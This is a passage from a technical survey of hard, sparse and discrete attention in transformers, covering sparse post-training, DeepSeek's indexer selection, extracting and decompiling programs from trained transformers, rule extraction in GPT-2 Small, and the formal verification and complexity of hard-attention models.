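Models can manage with far fewer positions if they are allowed to adapt. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued the training of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a gate between every pair of positions. Each gate is either open or closed, at random, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and the key:

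$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the ordinary softmax weight. A closed gate ($A_{ij} = 0$) blocks position $j$ completely. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to the prediction loss staying at or below a target. The pressure to close gates increases automatically while the loss is below the target and eases when the loss is above it.

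| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Open gates after training | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target loss. The targets correspond to perplexity increases of about 2% and 4%, which are small but larger than the increase from rounding the weights. OLMo largely kept its performance on a range of benchmarks.

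A causal mask allows 2,080 pairs of positions in a 64-token sequence. If the percentages refer to these pairs, a typical head in the sparse GPT-2 uses only about five of them, so it attends to nothing at most of the 64 query positions. Because the gates act after softmax and the remaining weights are not rescaled, the head outputs zero at those positions and needs no sink. The same calculation for OLMo gives slightly more than one open gate per query position.

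Such sparse attention is much easier to trace. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that preserved at least 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one when they replaced the outputs of all other heads. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the remaining heads showed the pattern of induction heads.

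Like the selectors of RASP, the gates make a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair of positions. If each gate opened whenever $q_i \cdot k_j$ was positive, instead of by a random draw, it would add a single quadratic inequality to the path condition, with no comparison between competing positions.

However, a head can still be soft when a gate is open. The gates select a discrete set of positions, but the weights within that set are graded, because each softmax weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on the scores of all visible positions, including those behind closed gates. Suppose that in a GPT-2 head, where queries and keys have 64 entries, $q_i \cdot k_j$ is 8 for one position and −8 for the 63 others. The first gate is almost certainly open and the rest are almost certainly closed. After division by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, the scores are 1 and −1, so softmax gives the open position a weight of 0.105.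 The head copies about a tenth of that position's value, and changing the score of any of the 63 blocked positions would change this fraction.

Training also changed the models' weights, so the results apply to new models that are close to the originals. They show that a sparse solution exists near the original weights, but not that GPT-2 or OLMo already used one. The short sequences further limit the results, because softmax has the most difficulty concentrating attention on long texts, and the GPT-2 experiments covered only a small part of the 1,024 tokens the model can read.

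Draye and colleagues argue that keeping a fixed number of top positions is a bad substitute for this training, because imposing that limit on a finished model breaks performance and forces every query to use the same number of positions. The objection about performance doesn't necessarily apply to a model that learns to work with the limit.

### Models with built-in selection

Several large models now select positions as part of their design. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small additional network, the indexer, which gives every earlier position $s$ an index score for the current position $t$:

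$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h} \cdot \text{ReLU}\big(q^I_{t,h} \cdot k^I_s\big)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, which have their own queries, keys and weights $w$. All the attention heads in the layer read only from the 2,048 positions with the highest index scores, and every other position gets a weight of exactly zero. *LiteTopK* (2026) calls the method the foundation of widely deployed models.

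DeepSeek built this model from an already trained model with ordinary attention. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the combined attention weights of all the heads. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 944 billion tokens. The indexer continued to learn only by imitating attention, and the rest of the model learned only from its prediction loss.

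The sparse version selects 2,048 positions, which is 1.6% of the text at the maximum length of about 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek reports no substantial loss on standard benchmarks compared with the dense model, and the sparse version scored four points higher on one independent test of long texts. This is strong evidence that a large model can do without most positions once it has been trained to, although 2,048 positions is still far more than one.

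Attention within the selected set is ordinary softmax, as the formula in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) shows, so fixing the set doesn't make the layer affine. At the maximum length of about 131,000 positions, a hard head has one possible outcome per position for each query, while there are more than $10^{4500}$ ways to select 2,048 positions. On texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the indexer selects everything, so it adds no branches.

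The selection is still useful for analysis because, on a fixed path, it gives an exact list of the positions that a layer can read, with no error bound needed. A position outside the list can affect that layer only if its index score becomes high enough for it to enter the list. When this happens, another position drops out and the output jumps, but the jump is small if both have little attention weight. The limit of 2,048 positions also restrains dispersion, the shrinking of softmax weights on long texts, because at least one selected position must always get a weight of 1/2,048 or more.

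Later DeepSeek models compress the text before selecting from it, so a selected entry no longer corresponds to a single token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer. One merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries and then selects among them. The other compresses the text much more strongly and applies dense attention to all the resulting entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read a cache compressed at 128 to 1. On a text of a million tokens, each of those 20 layers spreads softmax attention over about 7,800 entries without selecting among them.

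*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) drops the layers with dense attention. Of its 40 layers, 38 select from compressed entries and also read a window of recent tokens. DeepSeek trained the model with sparse attention from the beginning, on sequences of 64,000 tokens, so the selection doesn't replace dense attention learned earlier. To save memory and computation, some layers reuse the set that an earlier layer selected. These layers add no selection branches, but they still compute their own softmax weights over the shared set.

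## Programs extracted from trained transformers

The large models with built-in selection still use graded softmax weights within the selected set. Researchers have made much smaller transformers more discrete by training them so that each head ends up copying from a single position, which allows the trained model to be converted directly into code. Others have extracted programs from ordinary transformers, which keep their softmax attention. Unlike decompilers for compiled models, these methods have no source program to recover, so the extracted programs are evidence about what training produces.

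### Training heads to copy from one position

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer's weights so that each part corresponds to a statement in a RASP-like program. Every variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, as in a Tracr model. A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and has a table that pairs each possible query value with exactly one key value. If several positions match, the head copies from the closest one. If none match, it copies from a marker at the start of the sequence.

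Gradient descent can't train such choices directly, because a small change in the weights either leaves a discrete choice as it was or flips it completely. Friedman and colleagues therefore gave each option a learned score and used Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature and applies softmax. Suppose a head has to choose which of three variables to read, and the learned scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the noise at one training step is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the totals are 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3, which give these weights:

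| Temperature | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.359 | 0.297 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.549 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.000 |

At a high temperature, the head reads a blend of all three variables, so training gets information about each. As the temperature falls, each sample approaches a single choice. The method chooses positions the same way, so attention gradually becomes one-hot. After training, the researchers remove the noise, keep the highest-scoring option for each choice, and translate the model into Python by a fixed procedure.

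One model learned a small induction program. Its first head copies the previous token to each position. Its second head finds a position whose previous token is the current letter and copies the number at that position. Heads like these can't count, so the design also includes heads that sum a value over all matching positions. The MLPs act as lookup tables.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to real numbers and called the result the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of single numbers. Each head copies one of them unchanged from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two of them into a new one. During training, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 while the sampling shifts from softmax to sparsemax, which is entmax with $\alpha = 2$. Under sparsemax, an option gets all the weight once its lead is at least as large as the temperature.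 At a temperature of 0.1, the lead of 0.4 in the example gives weights of exactly 0, 1 and 0.

### Reading off the code

A Transformer Program contains its rules as tables, but the Discrete Transformer's heads and MLPs still need interpreting. Zhang and colleagues use validation data to test whether each head always copies from a fixed number of steps back, or whether it copies the largest or smallest value in a window of recent positions. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run a genetic search for a short formula that reproduces them. They then start from the output and replace each variable with its definition until only the original inputs remain.

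One task is to tell whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. The extracted program copies the previous bit $x_{t-1}$ and combines it with the current bit $x_t$. After simplification, it computes

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

This gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for different bits and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two 1s.

The extracted code scored 100% on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks and at least 98% on two more. It failed on the other two, scoring 67% on `div_3` and 2% on `magnetic`. It also had small errors on five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. The inputs were only ten items long, and the benchmark left out tasks such as recognising palindromes, whose rules don't fit the formulas the search can produce.

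The 20 successes include parity, which small transformers failed to learn in the comparison of seven theories. The difference is probably due to the set-up, because on tasks that track a running state the Discrete Transformer can read its own earlier outputs and only has to combine the previous answer with the current bit.

Another experiment shows that the same decision can occur in different parts of a model. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the model normally copies the previous number and computes $x_{t-1} + \text{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the model instead learned a head that selects the larger number directly. Recording only selection patterns would reveal one path in the original model and two in the modified one, although both models compute the same function.

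### What the constraint costs

Zhang and colleagues point out that a hard head brings in information from only one other position per layer, so tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. To compute a running average, they kept soft attention and treated averaging as an extra operation.

The constraint also makes training harder. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained Transformer Programs on nine tasks, using 48 configurations of the model and five random seeds for each. Earlier work had measured accuracy on single output tokens, but a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so they also measured accuracy on complete answers. These are results for the best models on six of the tasks:

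| Task | Correct tokens | Correct complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Counting each symbol | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Some of the loss comes from making soft choices discrete. Partway through one addition run, the soft model got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from the same weights got only 14.16% right. The soft model presumably still depended on blends of choices that no single choice could replace.

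Changes to the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy. Rebalancing the lengths of the numbers raised addition accuracy from 2.73% to 58.48%, and the final training recipe reached 76.30%. The architecture can therefore represent much better programs than the original training produced. However, when Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand, some operations needed many layers or large lookup tables, though more compact versions may exist.

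### Translating an ordinary transformer exactly

An ordinary transformer has none of these constraints, but its weights don't come with named variables. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by rewriting the whole model as a program and then simplifying that program. The program is written in Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP, whose selectors hold real-valued scores instead of true-or-false entries. `aggregate` applies softmax to these scores, and a program can add several selectors before the softmax.

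Every program starts with the variables `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot vectors for the token and the position number. Call these vectors $t_i$ and $p_i$ at position $i$. The first layer of a GPT-2-style model receives $E t_i + P p_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are the learned embedding matrices. If $M$ combines a head's query and key matrices, the attention score of position $j$ for position $i$ expands into four terms:

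$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top M (E t_j + P p_j) = t_i^\top (E^\top M E)\,t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top M P)\,p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M E)\,t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M P)\,p_j$$

Each term becomes a selector with a readable matrix. For example, $E^\top M E$ has a row for every query token and a column for every key token, so each entry is the contribution of one query-key pair to the score. The size of this matrix depends on the vocabulary, not the model's width. The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of token vectors and an average of position vectors. MLPs become elementwise operations.

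Repeating this for every layer gives a program with exactly the same outputs as the model if layer normalisation is linear. Huang and colleagues approximately satisfy this condition by replacing the standard deviations with learned constants, much as Baroni and colleagues replaced them with fixed averages in GPT-2.

However, the exact program is far too long to read. For a model with four layers of four heads, it has 16,201,616 lines. In each layer, every head makes a new version of each existing variable, and splitting the MLP into one function per input then doubles the total. The number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 over the four layers. Each head also needs a selector for every pair of variables it receives. In the last layer, this comes to 4 × 2,000² = 16 million selectors, which account for nearly all of the program's lines.

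### Pruning and simplifying the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove connections and measure the effect on the output. Removing a connection means replacing the information it carries with a learned constant, which is the same for every input and position. They give each connection a trainable gate and minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times \text{expected number of connections kept}$$

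The first term measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities are from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter but less faithful program. Pruning removes whole heads and MLPs first, then paths through the remaining ones, and finally individual selectors, so the millions of lines are never written out.

The program extracted from a model that reports the most frequent letter in a string has 16,201,616 lines before pruning and three after. The pruned program averages the token vectors over all positions, uses each letter's share as the score for outputting that letter, and applies softmax. A one-layer model for the same task reduced to essentially the same program.

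The last step tries to replace the remaining learned parts with primitives from a library. Selector primitives include "key equals query" and "the position just before the query". MLP primitives include passing the input through unchanged and converting a vector to a one-hot vector that marks its largest entry. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the selectors and 19% of the MLP operations. If no primitive fits a selector, the method simplifies the selector's matrix towards zeros and whole numbers. A person has to interpret any remaining MLP operations.

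The researchers measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same predictions at every scored position. Decompilation succeeds if some program reaches 90%, and they then choose the shortest such program. This is a reasonable standard for explaining a model, but a program that passes can still disagree with the model on up to one input in ten. In two of the published programs, the primitives lowered match accuracy to 80% and 86%.

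### Which models decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained decoders with one to four layers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In the table, a task counts as generalising if its best model got at least 90% of answers right at lengths of 101 to 150:

| | Generalised | Decompiled among these | Did not generalise | Decompiled among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
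| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks on which the models failed to generalise were parity, addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The overall pattern supports Zhou and colleagues' conjecture about length generalisation and short programs, now with evidence about the models' internal computation.

Linearising layer normalisation was the obstacle for all five languages whose models generalised but didn't decompile. Task difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures. For brackets with limited nesting, the models for depths of 2, 4 and 12 decompiled, but the one for depth 3 did not. Another model that didn't decompile was trained on a language that C-RASP can't express, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0.

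For each task, the researchers kept the model that generalised best among many configurations, so neither the totals nor the table shows how often ordinary training gives a decompilable model. They also trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. Of these 80 models, 56 decompiled. The rate was lowest for counting from one number to another (one in ten) and highest for sorting and finding the most frequent symbol (ten in ten). On a task that interleaves three majority problems, two models decompiled although none of the ten generalised, while on a copying task, three of the models that generalised didn't decompile.

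The criterion is also hard to meet for models that fail on long inputs, because the program has to reproduce their mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore retried six such models using only inputs of the lengths seen in training, on which the models were almost perfect. Three decompiled, but the other three still didn't, so a model can solve a task at training lengths without having a short program that this method can find.

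### Copying and sorting

One of the recovered programs copies a list of distinct numbers. In simplified notation, it is

```
previous   = aggregate(select(k=pos, q=pos, k == q-1), token)
following  = aggregate(select(k=previous, q=token, k == q), token)
prediction = softmax(project(following) + bias)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9. It has a start marker before it and a separator after it, and the model has to repeat the list after the separator. The first line stores the preceding token at each position:

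| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `previous` | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

The second line finds the position whose `previous` equals the current token and copies the token there. At the separator, a special rule matches the start marker instead, so the model outputs 14. At 14 it copies 23, at 23 it copies 6, and so on. After the final 9, no number is left to retrieve, so the bias makes the model output an end marker.

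This induction head closely fits the idea of attention as branching. The first selector depends only on positions, so it adds no branches. The second selects different positions for different lists, and each selection corresponds to a branch. However, the method scales its primitives by 10,000, which makes their attention almost perfectly hard. The original weights often have large magnitudes too, but we can't tell from the program exactly how hard the model's own attention was. The program and the model agree on 94% of inputs.

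The program for sorting, which comes from a model with one layer and one head, uses attention differently:

```
larger     = aggregate(select(k=token, q=token, A), token)
choice     = element_wise_op(larger)
prediction = softmax(project(choice))
```

The learned matrix `A` gives the highest scores to numbers slightly above the current one, and lower scores to numbers further above it. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the separator attends most to the smallest number, so the output starts with 4. At 4, attention gives some weight to each of 9, 10 and 15. If their scores were 2, 1.5 and 0, for instance, the weights would be 57%, 35% and 8%. The elementwise operation in the MLP then makes the discrete choice by picking the largest entry, so the next output is 9.

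When the current number is 15, no larger number is left. The scores for numbers up to 15 are nearly equal, so attention spreads across them, and the MLP responds to this diffuse pattern by ending the list. A saturated head would remove this signal because, unless the scores tied exactly, it would put all its weight on whichever number scored slightly higher, giving the MLP the same kind of input as a real match.

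Adding selectors can also express "and". One program copies lists in which tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens do not. It adds two selectors, one matching the current token and one matching the token before it, so only the position that satisfies both gets the highest score. The same arithmetic prevents Tracr from putting "or" into a single head. After further training, the copying model performed equally well, but its program had become more complicated. An MLP now combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable before a single selector compared them.

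### Programs without saturated attention

The three-line program for the most frequent letter spreads its attention evenly over the text, as a saturated head does when it computes majority. The program for brackets nested at most four deep works similarly. It averages over all the tokens so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. There is exactly one start marker, so its share serves as the unit for converting the other shares back into counts. Another opening bracket is allowed if

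$$\text{share of opening} - \text{share of closing} < 4 \times \text{share of start marker}$$

After four opening brackets, the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. Both sides equal 4/5, so the program doesn't allow a fifth.

For depths of 2 and 12, however, the models gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights. Suppose an opening bracket scores ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than a closing one, so that softmax gives it twice the weight. In a balanced string, the opening brackets then get twice the total weight of the closing ones, and the MLP can check for that ratio instead of equal shares. A saturated head would give the closing brackets no weight, so its output would not depend on how many there were. The program for depth 2, which used softmax, was correct on all test inputs of up to 150 tokens.

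A model can therefore have a short, readable program without saturated attention. The sorting program and these unequal bracket weights are the clearest evidence, since both depend on graded weights.

Graded weights also don't rule out an exact discrete description. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. The restricted programs don't use `pos`, they round their results to a fixed number of bits, and every score in their selectors is either minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive fraction. The exponential in softmax then turns each score into zero or a fraction, so comparing attention shares amounts to comparing counts. With $a$ opening brackets of weight 2 and $b$ closing brackets of weight 1, for example, the condition that the opening brackets hold at least two thirds of the weight is

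$$\frac{2a}{2a + b} \ge \frac{2}{3}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad a \ge b$$

Such a program branches on comparisons between counts rather than on which positions a head selects, so a path analysis of it would need to record the outcomes of these comparisons.

All these models are small and trained on a single task. They also use learned absolute position embeddings, as GPT-2 does, while most current language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short RASP program because its training data are so varied. They suggest that parts of a language model might, and cite induction heads as an encouraging sign.

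### Rules in GPT-2 Small

No one has decompiled a language model in this way. The nearest evidence is in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), which describes single attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The method first uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable topic or word. The aim is to use the features in a head's input to predict when a feature in its output is active.

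The simplest rules are skip-grams, such as "If" followed later by "then". Each rule pairs a key feature with a query feature. The pair must raise the attention score, and the key's value must activate the output feature. The method predicts that the output feature is active whenever the text contains any pair on the list. To find good pairs, it takes the 100 most promising keys and the 100 best queries for each, then ranks these 10,000 candidates by their estimated effect on the output feature.

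Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the choice of input features may partly explain this, because they aren't necessarily the best units for describing attention. The test was also fairly easy. Half the examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, and the other half were random texts that didn't activate it, few of which were near misses. The rules also predict only whether a feature is active, not the model's output.

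### Absence and counting rules

A skip-gram rule assumes that the query attends only to the matching key, whatever else is in the text. This assumption often fails because positions compete for attention. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where the query "com" attends to "://". The word "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" than "://" does (0.097 compared with 0.079, for equally active features), but its value doesn't activate the output feature. If "twitter" appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. The full rule is that "://" must be present and "twitter" absent.

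Such absence rules are common. Friedman and colleagues found a potential distractor like "twitter" for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer (over a third, according to the paper's introduction), and for a larger share in later layers. These estimates are rough because the study examined only the strongest pair for each feature. For features with a distractor, 5% to 25% of the texts containing the skip-gram also contained the distractor.

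Absence rules are compatible with hard attention because the path condition for selecting a position already requires that no other position scores higher. A list of skip-grams leaves out this part of the condition, which may be one reason it makes wrong predictions.

The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with a single choice. Friedman and colleagues took texts that activated a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of a distracting word at the beginning. On average, the feature became less active as they added more copies. If one copy already had the highest score, a hard head would attend only to it, and further copies would change nothing. Nor would they change the output of a saturated head, because averaging identical values gives the same value. The copies have different position vectors, which could explain some of the decline, but the decline is what we would expect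 from softmax, where each added copy takes a little more weight.

Counting rules are even less like choosing one position. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues report only a few such cases and don't estimate how common they are. A head can count in the same way as Tracr's `selector_width`, by dividing its attention between the repeated word and a fixed token at the start of the text, but with softmax the two don't need equal scores. If each occurrence of "games" gets one fifth of the start token's weight, the start token's share of their combined weight is 5/6 after one occurrence, 5/7 after two and 5/8 after three. A saturated head with the same scores would put all its weight on the start token regardless of the count.

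## Verifying hard-attention transformers and extracted programs

A short extracted program is easy to read, but only a proof can establish that it gives the right answer on every input. Hard attention helps because, at least without position encodings, an algorithm can in principle settle questions about inputs of every length. No such algorithm exists for saturated and softmax attention with unlimited precision. In practice, researchers have proved results about all inputs only for short programs and very small networks.

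### Emptiness and equivalence

For transformers that accept or reject strings, theorists mostly study whether a given transformer accepts any string (emptiness checking) and whether two transformers accept the same strings (equivalence checking).

Many practical questions reduce to emptiness. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a model that should accept only texts in which a suitable value comes right after every key. To check this, one can build a second model that accepts exactly the texts that the first model accepts and in which some key lacks such a value. The first model meets the requirement exactly when the second accepts nothing.

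If inputs have a maximum length, a computer can verify the model by running it on every string, but a vocabulary of 10 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per string allow more than $10^{100}$ strings. Without a maximum length, exhaustive testing never finishes.

### Large counters in small models

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, prove that emptiness and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers that get position information only from masking. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the problem's description, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. Under standard assumptions, solving them takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This remains true even if the model stores every number in a fixed number of bits.

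The reason is that a small model can enforce a very long count. One of the paper's examples is a program that accepts only strings of this form:

```
0000a#0001b#0010c# ... #1111b#
```

At each `#`, a head with rightmost tie-breaking finds the previous `#`, and the program checks that the four bits before the current `#` are the next binary number after the four bits before the previous one. Another head checks that the letters are in a permitted order. The shortest accepted string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 20 bits instead of four, it has about 23 million symbols, while the program grows only moderately.

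The proof then stacks many such counts as the rows of a table. Each cell attends to the most recent cell with the same binary label, which is the one directly above it. A row can therefore represent the memory of a simple computer at one moment, and the transformer checks that each row follows correctly from the row before. With $n$-bit labels, a row has $2^n$ cells. If the computer uses these cells as a binary counter that counts from all zeros to all ones, it needs at least $2^{2^n}$ rows, which is more than $10^{308}$ for $n = 10$.

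A search that starts with short inputs would in practice never reach the first string such a model accepts. Translating the model into a form that is easier to check doesn't help either, because the translation can be enormous. If a finite automaton accepts any string at all, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an equivalent automaton needs a doubly exponential number of states. An equivalent linear temporal logic formula or recurrent network has to be exponentially larger than the transformer.

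The construction depends on finding the most recent match, which is also what an induction head does. If every head breaks ties to the left under the same masking, the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time.

These are worst-case results, and there is no evidence that ordinary training produces such counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters and may be easier to verify.

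### Undecidability with saturated and softmax attention

Saturated attention can average, which makes it possible to multiply counts. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, use this to prove that emptiness is undecidable, even for models with two layers, one uniform head per layer, and no masking or position encodings. Uniform attention is the same under softmax and saturated attention, so the result covers both.

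Suppose a string has three a's, two b's and an end marker, so six positions in total. A uniform head computes the share of a's, which is 3/6. An MLP keeps this number at the positions that hold a b and replaces it with zero elsewhere. The next uniform head averages the result:

$$\frac{2 \times \frac{3}{6}}{6} = \frac{3 \times 2}{6^2}$$

The numerator is the product of the two counts. By combining such products, a model can check whether the counts solve a polynomial equation. For $x^2 - 2y^2 - 1 = 0$, it would accept this string, because 9 − 8 − 1 = 0. The model accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has such a solution is Hilbert's tenth problem. Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, proved that no algorithm can solve it.

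Uniform heads add no branches, so the difficulty does not come from the number of attention choices. Another proof in the same paper makes this clearer. It amounts to a path analysis of saturated transformers without position encodings or masking. All occurrences of a letter have the same vector in these models, so a head selects either all of them or none. With two letters and an end marker, there are three kinds of position, and each can select any of seven non-empty combinations of them. Each layer therefore has at most 7³ = 343 selection patterns, however long the text is.

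On each path, the vectors are ratios of polynomials in the letter counts, and the path condition is a finite list of polynomial inequalities. A finite number of paths therefore covers all inputs of all lengths. But no algorithm can decide in general whether any whole numbers satisfy such a path condition.

Real computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, which makes it decidable again whether a model accepts any string. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that a model with fixed-width arithmetic and repeating position encodings can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any very long string it accepts must contain a stretch that can be cut without changing the answer. If the model accepts anything, it therefore accepts a string of at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. Their models have no masking, so this doesn't conflict with the much longer counters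 above. For saturated attention with sufficiently rich position encodings, the problem becomes undecidable again if the precision grows even logarithmically with input length.

| Attention | Position information | Precision | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, rightmost ties | Masking only | Fixed or unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hard, leftmost ties only | Masking only | Fixed or unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
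| Saturated or softmax, two layers | None | Grows with length | Undecidable |
| Saturated or softmax | Repeating encodings | Fixed | In NEXPTIME |

### Checking C-RASP programs with Kind2

Jiang and colleagues check C-RASP programs, which combine positions only by counting, with software that engineers already use for embedded systems. They translate each program into Lustre, a language in which every variable is a stream with one value per time step, and pass it to Kind2, a model checker for Lustre. This method can succeed on many individual programs, but it is not guaranteed to give an answer. They cite a 2026 proof that even checking whether a C-RASP program recognises a trivial language is undecidable.

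The bracket-balance program from earlier becomes the following, with "(" coded as 0 and ")" as 1:

```
opens      = (0 -> pre(opens)) + (if input = 0 then 1 else 0);
closes     = (0 -> pre(closes)) + (if input = 1 then 1 else 0);
violation  = closes > opens;
violations = (0 -> pre(violations)) + (if violation then 1 else 0);
balanced   = (violations = 0) and (opens = closes);
```

The operator `pre` gives a variable's previous value, and `0 ->` supplies 0 at the first step, where there is none. In C-RASP, `opens` is a count over all positions so far, but in Lustre it is a running total that changes by at most 1 per step. The Lustre version summarises a text of any length in three whole numbers, which allows proofs by induction. For instance, `violations` never decreases, so once it is above zero, the program rejects every continuation of the text.

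To test a property, one adds it to the program as a check. If the check fails, Kind2 reports an input that makes it fail. For example, the line `check not (closes = 3) or balanced` requires any text with exactly three closing brackets so far to be balanced, and the string `)))` is a counterexample.

Comparing two programs works the same way. Both run on the same input, and the check requires the second to accept every finished string that the first accepts. The bracket program passes this check against a program that only compares the two totals. The check fails in the other direction because `)(` has equal totals but isn't balanced.

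Jiang and colleagues used these checks to find smaller versions of known programs. A random search proposes a candidate, and Kind2 checks whether it is equivalent to the original. If it isn't, the counterexample becomes a new test case for the search. Within a limit of 300 seconds, this produced a program with a proof of equivalence for 15 of 18 languages. These are some of the results:

| Language | Rounds | Search time | Verification time |
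|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9 | 4.8 s | 19.9 s |
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 s | 41.7 s |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 22 | 88.7 s | 42.4 s |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | 27 | 63.9 s | 90.8 s |
| Brackets nested at most three deep | 12 | No result in time | No result in time |

A timeout means the search found no correct program in time, so it isn't necessarily a failure of Kind2. In a harder task, the search had to find a program that fit labelled examples and provably accepted nothing outside a given specification. This worked for 11 of the 18 languages, but not for balanced brackets.

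The proofs matter even when a program does well on tests. A search with 1,000 labelled examples and no checker produced an incorrect bracket program that still got 99.5% of the test strings right.

A proof about a program covers a network only if the two are known to behave identically. A transformer compiled from C-RASP meets this condition as long as its arithmetic satisfies the compiler's assumptions. Passing the 90% match criterion for decompilation is not enough, because the network may violate the proven property on the remaining inputs. The search used here learns programs directly from examples and doesn't involve a network.

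### Compact proofs about trained networks

A proof can also apply to the trained weights themselves, using an interpretation of the model only to make the proof shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one softmax head, no MLP and no layer normalisation, and its matrices contain 8,320 weights. The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and applied 102 proof strategies to them. Each proof establishes a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

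The models all work in roughly the same way. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, whatever the last number in the list, which supplies the query. The head therefore gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and it copies what it attends to into the output. If the list contains 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53% of the weight, which is far from hard attention, but the model can still output the correct answer.

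The simplest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes weighted averages. For the list 10, 20, 50, 7, the proof uses simpler lists that contain only the maximum 50, the final 7 and one other number from the list, such as 10, 10, 50, 7 and 20, 20, 50, 7. If the model is right on all these simpler lists, it must also be right on the original, because its output there is a kind of mixture of its outputs on the simpler lists. The proof then needs to check combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can use the worst-case order for each combination.

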